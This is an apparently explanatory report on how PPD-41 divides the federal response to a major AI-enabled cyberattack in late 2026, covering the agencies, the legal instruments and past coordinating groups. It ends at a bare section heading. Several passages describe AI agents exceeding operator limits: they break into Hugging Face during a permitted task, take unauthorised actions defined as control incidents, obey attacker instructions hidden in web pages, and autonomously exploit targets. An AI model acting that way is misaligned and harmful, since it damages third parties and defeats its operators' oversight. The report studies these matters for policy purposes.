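# Federal lead-agency arrangements for a major AI-enabled cyberattack

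## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the federal bodies that respond to them

Several federal bodies share responsibility for responding to cyberattacks in the United States, with no single agency in charge. For the most serious attacks, Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), issued in July 2016, assigns one lead agency to investigate the attacker, another to help the victims and a third to supply intelligence. By the end of 2026, software agents built on large language models were doing much of the hacking in some intrusions, which people had done in 2016, and the same agencies had to respond to attacks that moved faster and reached more victims at once.

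An AI-enabled cyberattack is an intrusion or disruption in which AI does a substantial part of the work, whether people direct it or an AI agent acts without any instruction to attack. Using a chatbot to tidy up a fraudulent email does not meet this definition. Nor does the theft of an AI model by itself, because the AI is the target and may not have been used to carry out the theft.

Many of the attacks that officials described in autumn 2026 relied on programs called agentic offensive frameworks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the federal civilian cyber agency, says that a language model drives these programs and that their agents automate stages of an attack. The best known is Artex; others include Cairn and PentAGI. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) explains that the operator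 describes a goal in words, the framework turns it into machine commands, and the agents carry those out with little further human input. An agent surveys the target's internet-facing systems and tests them for weaknesses. When a request fails, the agent alters it within moments and tries again, and it uses any password it finds. Canadian officials described cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

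American documents from this period use the term "super intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaced "artificial intelligence" with this term in government use. In the agencies' warnings, the new term covers ordinary AI tools and does not imply superhuman abilities.

### Three kinds of attack

A foreign state may use a model to spy or to do damage. Joyce (2026) gave a House committee two examples from Google's threat intelligence group, which she heads, in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*. A group with suspected links to China used an agent against technology firms in Asia, and the agent mapped the targets and switched between tools based on its own reasoning. A North Korean group sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and built up a stock that would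 have been impractical to manage by hand. Greig reports that in November Microsoft said it had evidence that prominent state-backed groups in China were using Artex.

Criminals use the same technology for money. Google caught one gang that had used a model to help find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. The gang planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google and the maker fixed it first. In June Joyce called this the only confirmed case of an attacker developing a zero-day exploit with AI, though she expected that others were already in use. She also pointed out that attackers can make do with weaker models if they wrap them in a "harness", software that applies the model to a particular job.

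In the first hours of an attack, defenders may be unable to tell whether a state or a criminal gang is responsible. The FBI has warned that both use Artex, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), so recognising the tool does not identify the attacker. Yet the government's powers depend heavily on who the attacker is, since a foreign intelligence service calls for different agencies and different law from a domestic thief.

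In the remaining kind of attack, an AI agent working on a permitted task breaks into a system without anyone ordering it to, because doing so helps with the task. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices, defined this as an "SI control incident," in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any adversary directed, and so breaches the limits the operator set.

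That wording excludes an agent that an outsider has tricked. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies count its action as instructed and classify the case as an attack by a state or criminals. The definition also covers more than hacking, so an agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident without attacking anyone's computers. When an agent does break into a system, there is no hostile party to identify, and the company that was running the agent will usually have the best evidence.

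### The threat in late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that the attacks targeted no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Martin reports that the frameworks are also easy to detect for now because they generate so much noise on a network. The NCSC did not expect that to last if later tools are designed for stealth. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had described an "unprecedented rise" in incidents as a prospect for the coming months. At that point, according to Martin, officials could cite a surge in the discovery of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching surge in their exploitation.

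The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 830 reports of unauthorised access for the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month from April to June. There were 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold in October. Victims file these reports, so one break-in at a cloud provider can produce many of them, but the count is also too low because it omits financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures do not separate those from the rest.

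American agencies have published less. CISA said that by November it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were among them. On 5 December the FBI issued a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which dates the campaigns to at least October and places them in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau did not identify the American agencies that the attackers had targeted and announced no arrests.

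The increase is hard to doubt. Private firms that help companies recover from break-ins told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. It is far less certain how much of the increase is due to AI. The Treasury, Justice and Defense departments all disclosed breaches that autumn, as did the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, two of the bodies that would help run a national response. Greig lists these cases without attributing them to AI. Skinner reports that officials blamed technical faults for most of a separate series of government outages.

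### The federal bodies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and the country's critical infrastructure, and assists organisations after an attack. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and the following spring. Axios' sources described it as a minor player in the administration's early planning for AI-driven hacking. Its acting director has since told staff that it plans to hire more than 300 people.

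The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates cybercrime and foreign hacking inside the United States. It is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service, so it can pursue a case before anyone knows whether the culprit is a criminal or a spy.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community and combines their findings. It commands no cyber forces and has no power to arrest anyone.

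The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects national security systems, the government systems that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. It also issues public warnings, often with the civilian agencies. In September 2026, for example, the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, defends the military's own systems and can attack an adversary's. One officer heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, an arrangement known as the dual hat.

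The National Cyber Director advises the president and coordinates cyber policy from an office in the White House complex. Congress created the post in January 2021 and gave it no operational forces. Axios reports that the office led the early calls with technology and security executives when AI models with strong hacking skills appeared in 2026.

Sector agencies are the departments responsible for particular parts of the economy, such as the Department of Energy for the power grid and the Treasury for banking. These agencies know their industries' operations, equipment and executives, which a general cyber agency often does not.

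The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models, largely through voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no police powers. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA refers to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same centre under a new name.

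### Critical infrastructure

Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A presidential directive of 2013 divided it into 16 sectors, and a memorandum of 2024 kept the list:

- chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defence industrial base, and commercial facilities such as stadiums and shopping centres;
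- energy, nuclear power, dams, and water and wastewater;
- communications, information technology, financial services and transport;
- food and agriculture, healthcare, emergency services, and government services and facilities.

Most of this infrastructure is privately owned. American investors built the telephone, rail and electricity networks, usually under public regulation, whereas many European countries long ran theirs as state enterprises. Officials have often put the private share at 85 per cent, but the origin of that figure is unclear, and the share differs greatly by sector. Local governments run most large drinking-water systems, for example, while banks and chemical plants are overwhelmingly private.

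Who owns the attacked network affects the federal response from the first hour. Even when hackers are inside a power company's network, a federal agency needs the company's consent, a court order or a statute that authorizes it to take over the network. In practice, most federal help begins with a phone call from the victim.

### Four kinds of legal instrument

The authority for all this lies in four kinds of document, and how long a power lasts depends on which kind created it.

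A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. It can bind private companies as well as agencies. Only another statute can repeal it, though a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution. Congress can include an expiry date, after which the powers the statute grants lapse unless both houses act.

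Some statutes direct an agency to fill in details by rule. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), for example, Congress required reports of serious incidents and left CISA to decide by rule exactly who must report and what they must report. An agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final rule, which has the force of law. To withdraw the rule, it must generally follow the same procedure and give reasons. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A court can set a rule aside if the agency went beyond the statute. Courts have had more room to do so since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

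An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch, published in the Federal Register. One example is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which gives the NSA a role in assessing advanced AI models. The president who issued an order, or a successor, can revoke it in a day. Congress can override it by statute or refuse to fund it, and courts can block it. An order directs officials, and it applies to private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power.

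A presidential directive, such as PPD-41, also instructs the executive branch, usually on national security. The Justice Department's lawyers advised in 2000 that a directive has the same legal force as an executive order. The practical difference is that a president may classify a directive and replace it with another classified one, so outsiders can find it hard to know whether an old directive is still fully in force. Directives do not lapse when the president who issued them leaves office, so PPD-41, issued by President Obama, continued to govern the federal response to cyberattacks under President Trump.

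A major AI-enabled cyberattack would therefore raise two questions about power. The immediate one is who leads the response, including which agency investigates, which helps the victims, and who settles disagreements between them during the attack. The other is what power the government would have over the companies that train and offer the most advanced AI models. At the hearing where Joyce testified, Chris Meserole, head of an association of those companies, said that the latest models could already carry out complex hacking tasks on their own, including finding previously unknown flaws. After a serious attack, officials would have reason to monitor such models more closely. Even after the response had ended, intelligence and military bodies might keep the power to demand access or information from developers, require changes, or delay a release.

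## How Presidential Policy Directive 41 divides a response

President Obama signed PPD-41 on 26 July 2016. Its text, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), has seven short sections and an annex. The directive sets principles for federal agencies responding to any cyber incident and divides their work into "lines of effort". It names lead agencies and provides for a temporary group to coordinate them only when there is a significant cyber incident. Whether anyone formally leads the response to an AI-enabled cyberattack therefore depends on how officials apply the definitions of "cyber incident" and "significant cyber incident".

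### Whether an AI agent's attack qualifies

A cyber incident is "an event occurring on or conducted through a computer network" that jeopardizes, or is about to jeopardize, computer systems, the information on them, or the infrastructure they control. The danger may be to integrity (data could be altered), confidentiality (data could leak) or availability (a system could stop working). A flaw in a system or its security procedures may also count if a "threat source" could exploit it, even if nobody has done so yet.

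An incident can meet this definition without a crime or a human attacker. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they put the platform's systems at risk whether or not anyone had told them to. The directive's opening paragraph supports this reading by listing malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to the country's networks. The principles in section III refer to protecting the nation from "malicious cyber activity", which a lawyer could cite against this reading, but the phrase describes a shared interest and does not narrow the definition.

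Under the directive, a cyber incident "may include" a vulnerability. If a frontier model finds a serious weakness in widely used software, officials could therefore treat the weakness itself as an incident before any break-in, though they are not obliged to.

Under Presidential Policy Directive 41, a cyber incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to U.S. national security, the economy or foreign relations, or to Americans' health, safety, civil liberties or public confidence. Officials don't have to wait for the harm to occur, and they can consider related incidents together even if none would qualify alone.

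The rule on related incidents could matter a great deal for AI-enabled attacks, which can reach many small targets at once, but PPD-41 does not define "related". A hundred break-ins by one gang surely are related. It is harder to say the same of a hundred break-ins by unconnected groups that all use Artex but have no common plan. The question would arise again if several agents from one model developer broke out of separate tasks in the same way, a case the directive's drafters probably did not foresee in 2016.

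To apply the definition, agencies use a severity scale from 0 to 5. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft of the plan for carrying out the directive, treats level 3 and above as significant and calls for some coordination from level 2. The scale describes each level in words and has no formula. Under the draft, the agencies on a White House committee set the level by consensus. If they cannot agree, the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, decides. If an AI agent reads files on one company's servers, that is clearly a cyber incident, but officials might well place it below level 3.

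A 2014 statute on the security of government systems requires federal agencies to identify "major incidents" on their own networks, and under the annex every major incident is automatically a significant cyber incident.

### The lines of effort and their leads

The response to any incident has three concurrent lines of effort, plus a fourth when the victim is a federal agency. The table lists the leads the directive names for significant incidents and what has since happened to them.

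| Line of effort | Main tasks | Lead named in 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigate at the victim's site, collect evidence, identify the attacker, link related incidents, disrupt the threat | Justice Department, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force | Same |
| Asset response | Give victims technical help, find others at risk, assess knock-on effects in a sector or region | Homeland Security, through its National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center | Homeland Security, through CISA |
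| Intelligence support | Build a shared picture of the threat, analyse trends, find gaps in knowledge | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Same office, which has moved the centre's core work elsewhere |
| Affected agency's own response | Keep services running, protect privacy, meet legal duties, deal with staff, press and Congress | The federal agency that is the victim | Same |

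The directive assigns this role to the Justice Department because in incidents this serious a foreign state may often be the culprit, or national security may be at stake in some other way. This rationale is weaker when the intruder is a company's own AI agent, but the FBI would still lead because the assignment does not depend on that reason. To attribute the attack, the FBI would have to establish which model acted, who was running it and what instructions it had received. Disruption might amount to persuading the company to switch the agent off, because PPD-41 itself gives the FBI no power to order that.

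Threat response and asset response overlap by design. Both teams talk to the victim and pass on what they learn, and their field staff may work from the victim's premises. Their work can also conflict, for instance if technicians want to wipe and rebuild a server that investigators want to preserve as evidence. The directive calls for balancing investigative needs, public safety and a quick return to normal operations, and gives none of them priority.

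A private company manages the consequences for its own business. The government "typically will not play a role" in that work, although the sector agency usually coordinates federal efforts to understand how far the disruption extends. Federal responders also generally defer to the victim on whether to tell other companies and the public. If an important federal interest requires a public statement, they coordinate it with the victim as far as possible. This deference was a sensible way to encourage companies to call for help in 2016, but it does more harm when an attacker's AI agents can try the same method on the next target within hours.

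The directive never defines "affected entity", so it is unclear how that deference would apply to a model developer. If an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another firm, that firm is plainly affected. The developer is the source of the harm, but it may also be a victim if the agent tampered with the developer's computers. If officials treated the developer as an affected entity, it could claim the same deference about disclosure as the firm its agent attacked.

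### Military and intelligence networks

The annex exempts two sets of networks from this scheme. The Secretary of Defense manages both threat response and asset response for the Defense Department's network, and CISA's draft plan assigns that work to Cyber Command. The Director of National Intelligence manages both for the intelligence agencies' networks through a dedicated security centre. Other agencies give support as appropriate, so the FBI may well help after a breach of the Pentagon's network, but it does not lead the response.

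These exceptions depend on which network is attacked, not on the subject matter, so they do not cover a private weapons manufacturer. The FBI and CISA would lead the response to an attack on such a company, and the Defense Department would take part as the sector agency for the defence industry.

In 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which re-established an interagency committee to coordinate the defence of all national security systems, including those of civilian agencies. Norris reports in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* that the memorandum also lets the NSA issue emergency directives and updates the rules for reporting incidents. During an attack, the NSA could therefore tell a civilian department how to protect a classified system while CISA led the help for the department's ordinary network.

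### The Cyber Response Group

The Cyber Response Group, a standing White House committee, sits above the agencies doing the work. It coordinates policy on significant cyber incidents, receives regular reports from the agencies, considers response options, plans public messages and settles issues that lower bodies pass up to it. If it needs a higher-level decision, it makes a recommendation to the NSC's Deputies Committee, which consists of the departments' second-ranking officials. The Principals Committee, where cabinet secretaries sit, is above the Deputies Committee, and the president is above both.

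The Cyber Response Group's usual members are senior officials from the departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the FBI and its joint task force, the Secret Service, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the NSA. The list does not name Cyber Command. The chair may invite the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and internet networks, when an incident requires it. The NSA therefore regularly takes part in policy discussions during a cyber emergency, even though it leads none of the lines of effort for civilian victims.

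### How a Cyber UCG forms and ends

The Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG) is the working body for one significant incident. Administrations have used it several times, among them after the SolarWinds espionage campaign came to light in December 2020. A group forms in any of these circumstances:

- the NSC's Principals Committee directs it;
- the NSC's Deputies Committee directs it;
- the Cyber Response Group directs it;
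- two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group, including the relevant sector agencies, request it;
- a significant cyber incident affects a company or public body on a list kept by the Secretary of Homeland Security, covering critical infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably have catastrophic regional or national effects.

None of these routes needs the president's signature, the victim's consent or a finding about who was responsible. That suits an AI-enabled attack, where identifying who was responsible may take longest. A group must form if the victim is on the Secretary's list. Otherwise, no agency can require one by itself, so if only CISA thinks a group is necessary, it has to persuade another agency or the White House.

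The wording about catastrophic effects closely follows a 2013 executive order, which told the Secretary to identify such infrastructure but barred the department from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. The order was meant for organisations such as power companies and large banks, and probably not for AI chatbots. An AI agent's attack that knocked out a listed power company would therefore automatically trigger the formation of a group, but a break-in at the agent's developer might not, even if officials found it alarming.

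The group normally consists of the lead agencies for threat response, asset response and intelligence support. Sector agencies join if the incident affects or is likely to affect their sector. AI developers have no sector of their own, and the nearest match is information technology, for which Homeland Security is the sector agency. The directive also allows state and local governments, foreign partners and private companies to take part when the facts require it, so a developer whose model was involved could be included. But under CISA's draft, participation from outside the federal government would occur only "in limited circumstances".

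Once a group exists, each responding agency must assign senior executives, staff and resources to it. The members agree on tasks and priorities, share information and intelligence, and keep public statements consistent. If the attack has physical effects, such as a blackout or contaminated water, the members form a combined group with the officials managing those effects.

A Cyber UCG has no fixed term. It must dissolve when the agencies no longer need their "enhanced coordination procedures" (plans for bringing in extra people and facilities when an incident exceeds normal capacity) or when one agency can handle the rest of the response. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review, with a report due within 30 days, and agencies must revise their own plans in light of it. The group leaves no permanent body, and any continuing control over model developers would need another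 legal basis.

### What a lead agency cannot do

Under PPD-41, the lead agency for a line of effort coordinates the other agencies' work in that line, both internally and with the other lines and the victim. It also recommends to the Cyber Response Group any further resources or action the response needs, but it cannot command another agency's people.

A Cyber UCG is meant to produce unity of effort and "not to alter agency authorities or leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities". Each department keeps operational control of its own staff and equipment unless the heads of the agencies concerned agree otherwise. Under Section VII of the official print (the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, 2016), nothing in the directive "alters, supersedes, or limits" the lawful authorities of federal agencies.

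Under the annex, when an attack has disrupted services to the public and a civilian department wants to restart the affected system, the FBI, Homeland Security and the White House budget office must give the department a joint written recommendation. Even within the government, the decision to restart still belongs to the department that owns the system.

Dividing the response makes legal sense because the FBI's power to search, CISA's power to help and the NSA's power to intercept come from different statutes, each with its own limits, and a president cannot merge them by directive. A single commander would also make it harder to keep intelligence gathering separate from police work on American networks. But settling disagreements between agencies takes time. A dispute goes first to the Cyber UCG, then to the Cyber Response Group, and if necessary to the deputies, the principals and the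 president. The attackers in the Canadian cases needed less than three hours. PPD-41 sets no deadline for forming a UCG or settling a dispute, so the speed of a response would depend heavily on whether officials had agreed in advance what each agency could do without seeking approval.

The NSA and Cyber Command play a supporting role when the victim is civilian. The NSA can contribute intelligence to the line of effort that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. According to CISA's draft, the Defense Department may assist with an incident outside its own network under its support procedures if a lead agency asks and the department agrees, or if the president directs it. The draft also notes that Cyber Command may act against threats from abroad in circumstances that other law specifies. PPD-41 does not create or remove any of these powers.

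### The National Cyber Director and the sector agencies since 2016

PPD-41 made the president's Cybersecurity Coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", chair of the Cyber Response Group. The White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. A later statute created the National Cyber Director and gave the director the lead in coordinating the government's integrated response to cyberattacks of significant consequence. The director does this chiefly by making sure that agencies have joint plans with clear lines of authority, and that they exercise and update those plans.

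The same statute leaves every agency head's authority unchanged and does not allow the director to direct a criminal or national security investigation, a military operation or an intelligence activity. The director therefore has a firmer legal footing than the Cyber Response Group but no more power to give orders. The public documents do not make clear whether the director is the "equivalent successor" who chairs the group. CISA's draft names only the Executive Office of the President, which contains both the NSC staff and the director's office.

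Under a 2021 statute, the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the director, may declare a "significant incident" if other resources are likely to be insufficient. A declaration makes a special fund available and puts CISA in charge of coordinating all federal asset response to that incident. It ends after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. The declaration is a separate decision from finding a "significant cyber incident" under PPD-41, and officials can form a Cyber UCG without it.

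The office's director, Sean Cairncross, left in November 2026 after losing favour in clashes with other officials over AI security, according to Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reports that the president's chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had pressed for the departure, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. On 19 November Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead the office. Matishak describes Davies as acting director, while the White House announcement, *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026), uses the full title. The post requires Senate confirmation, and the Senate had confirmed Davies for the Pentagon job about a year earlier.

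The position of the sector agencies changed too. The annex to PPD-41 takes its list of these agencies from a 2013 presidential directive, which President Biden replaced in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). The memorandum made CISA the national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure and expanded on duties that Congress had given the sector agencies. On paper, CISA now has two grounds for a central role in a response, as coordinator of the sector agencies and as lead for asset response.

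The White House left CISA out of the AI security task force it set up in 2026. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that without the agency, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. The task force makes policy and does not displace CISA as the lead for asset response. But the people who plan for an AI emergency and the people who would help its victims may not know each other's plans.

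### The unfinished response plan

PPD-41 called for a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, and Homeland Security issued one in 2016. CISA published a draft update, prepared with the National Cyber Director's office, in December 2024. The draft updates the names, separates detection from response, and specifies who makes each decision. It also gives companies a larger part through CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership in which government and industry plan together. The draft contains nothing specific to AI.

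The directive gave Homeland Security and the Justice Department 180 days to submit a "concept of operations", a working manual for the Cyber UCG. Eight years later, the draft listed such a manual among the tasks ahead, along with a process for scoring the severity of incidents and agreements for sharing information with partners, all of which officials would want to have ready before a fast-moving attack.

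Public comments on the draft closed on 14 February 2025. In August 2025, CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* still offered only the draft, and no final version appears to have come out since. The 2016 plan therefore appears to be the last completed version. Agencies may follow parts of the draft in practice, but according to its cover, it does not represent the government's final position.

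### The closing of the intelligence centre

PPD-41 routed intelligence support through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which no longer exists as a separate body. The centre was a small unit in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that combined what different agencies knew about a cyber threat. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced its closure as part of a reorganisation that would cut the whole office by nearly half.

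In a fact sheet on the reorganisation, ODNI argued that the centre was redundant because parts of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, already followed cyber threats, and numerous other executive branch bodies coordinated cyber issues. It estimated the saving at about $10 million a year. ODNI also described "refocusing" and "descoping" the centre and moving its core functions and expertise to the council and to ODNI's Mission Integration staff, so the work may have continued after the closure.

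Critics objected to the reorganisation as a whole. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that the office needed reform but said he had no confidence in Gabbard to carry it out, citing what he called a record of politicising intelligence. The fact sheet gives the existence of many cyber offices as a reason for closing the centre. Lisa Monaco, then the president's homeland security adviser, gave that as the reason for opening it in 2015, arguing that no single government body was producing coordinated assessments of cyber threats and sharing them quickly.

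Which side is right depends on whether the staff who moved can still assemble a common picture within hours, which outsiders cannot easily see. Writing assessments for policymakers is a different job from supporting a live response, where the FBI may hold evidence from a victim's server and the NSA an intercept about the same attacker. Combining such intelligence quickly is especially important in an AI-enabled attack that could come from a state or a gang. The closure has changed less legally. PPD-41 makes ODNI the lead and the centre only its channel, so ODNI must still coordinate intelligence.

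### The planned revision

Late in 2025 the administration was preparing to re-examine PPD-41 as part of carrying out a new cyber strategy, according to four people familiar with the plans cited in DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. Officials would also re-examine NSM-22 and NSPM-13, a classified memorandum that governs which agencies may launch cyber operations and how they obtain approval.

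The strategy came out on 6 March 2026, the same day Trump signed an executive order against cybercrime (Archie, Boynton and colleagues, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Combating Cybercrime*, 2026). Other cyber policies changed in the following months, including the memorandum on national security systems. Another policy, dated 12 August, ordered a programme to let private companies carry out surveillance and disruption operations (Chertoff, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, 2026).

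No revised PPD-41 appears to have become public by early December 2026. A classified replacement is possible, but it would be poorly suited to this purpose because power companies, hospitals and state governments need to know whom to call. The 2016 text remains the best public evidence of who would lead. It badly needs revision because the Cybersecurity Coordinator, the Homeland Security directorate that became CISA in 2018 and the intelligence centre have all gone, and it does not mention the National Cyber Director, whom Congress made responsible for coordinating the plans.

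## How the coordinating group worked in past incidents

Since PPD-41 took effect, the government has formed four publicly known Cyber UCGs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). One dealt with the SolarWinds espionage campaign, one with attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, and one with the Salt Typhoon break-ins at telephone companies. The other prepared the country for cyberattacks connected with Russia's war in Ukraine. The number could be higher, because the White House does not have to announce a group. All four predate cyberattacks in which AI agents did much of the hacking, but they show how long officials take to organise a response and where they run into difficulty.

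### SolarWinds, December 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company and hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which customers then installed. The break-in began as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025), in *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?*, estimate that the spying on customers went unnoticed for roughly nine months. Two private companies, FireEye and Microsoft, discovered it in late 2020.

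On 13 December, before a coordinating group existed, CISA issued an emergency directive telling civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off. Three days later the FBI, CISA and ODNI announced in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* that they had formed a Cyber UCG under PPD-41. According to a follow-up on 5 January, CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), National Security Council staff had set up the group on President Trump's behalf.

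The agencies kept to the roles in the directive. The FBI looked for victims, collected evidence and worked on attribution. CISA sent out technical warnings and built a free tool for detecting suspicious activity. ODNI coordinated intelligence collection to fill gaps in what the group knew. The NSA, which was not a member of the group, supported the three agencies with intelligence and technical advice. It also worked with companies to assess the scale of the breach and gave guidance to the Defense Department, its contractors and the owners of national security systems.

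About 18,000 customers had received the tainted software, but the Russians had gone further into only a small fraction of those networks. Ugoretz (2021) told a Senate committee in *Statement of Tonya Ugoretz* that by March the FBI had identified nine federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organisations in that group. Responders could then concentrate on well under one per cent of the affected customers.

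Ugoretz, who then ran the FBI's cyber division, gave much of the credit to companies that came forward quickly. To compel a company to hand over evidence, the bureau must specify what it wants, and it often needs probable cause and a court's approval first. Ugoretz told the senators there was "no substitute for quick, voluntary action" by the owners of American networks.

For the first two months, nobody was in charge of the whole response. In mid-February 2021 the Biden administration gave that job to Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser. Ihme and colleagues also argue that the NSA could not collect intelligence on the attackers because they were operating from inside the United States. They cite the group's 5 January assessment for this, but the joint statement from that day contains no such finding. Ugoretz did testify in general terms that foreign adversaries use American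 infrastructure to reach their victims.

### Microsoft Exchange, March 2021

The group coordinating the response to SolarWinds was still at work on 2 March 2021, when Microsoft announced that hackers had been exploiting zero-day flaws in Exchange, its email server software, since January. They had installed web shells on many servers. These are small pieces of code that let an intruder control a machine remotely, even after the owner fixes the original flaw. Once Microsoft published the flaws and the fix, other hacking groups began exploiting the flaws too. The White House (2021) later said hackers had compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks worldwide before the fix.

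The National Security Council formed a second Cyber UCG in the week of 8 March, as Psaki and Neuberger (2021) announced, with the same three members and the same support from the NSA. On 15 March, private companies attended a meeting of its leaders for the first time. The government asked Microsoft for a solution that small businesses could use without specialists, and Microsoft released a tool that applied a temporary fix with one click. CISA worked out how to count the servers that remained exposed, so the group could see how much of the problem was left. The NSA and CISA published advisories on the hackers' techniques, and the NSA again advised military and intelligence organisations and defence contractors.

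By the end of March, owners had removed thousands of web shells, but hundreds remained on American servers. On 13 April the Justice Department announced that the FBI had obtained a court's permission to delete them. The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete only the web shell itself. With the court's approval, the FBI did not need the owners' consent, but it tried to notify them by email, directly or through their internet providers. By design, the operation removed only the remaining web shells of one early hacking group. It did not fix the flaws in Exchange or search for other malicious software.

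On 19 April the White House (2021) stood down both groups, saying that many more organisations had installed the fixes, that the number of victims had fallen, and that ordinary procedures would cover the rest. It also called the companies' participation a precedent for future incidents. Ihme and colleagues criticise the handover because they found that no federal body coordinated the remaining SolarWinds work, and that a month later most agencies had not filed the legally required reports on its effects.

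In one of the two cases, formal attribution came after the coordinating group had ended. The government blamed Russia for SolarWinds and imposed sanctions on 15 April, four days before the SolarWinds group ended. It did not formally blame hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security for the Exchange attack until 19 July, three months after the Exchange group ended.

### The auditors' findings

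GAO published its review of the two responses in January 2022. Its auditors read the agencies' plans, directives and after-action reports and interviewed officials, so the lessons in the review are largely the agencies' own. The officials thought that working with companies had made the response more efficient and that a single forum for discussion had improved coordination among agencies and with industry.

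They also named two obstacles. Sharing information between agencies was "often slow, difficult, and time consuming", even though a Cyber UCG is meant to make it easier. Investigators could collect only limited evidence because agencies differed in how much data they had kept. GAO thought a May 2021 executive order could help with both if agencies carried it out effectively. GAO had reason to be cautious, since about 900 of the roughly 3,700 cybersecurity recommendations it had made since 2010 were still outstanding.

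### Salt Typhoon, October 2024

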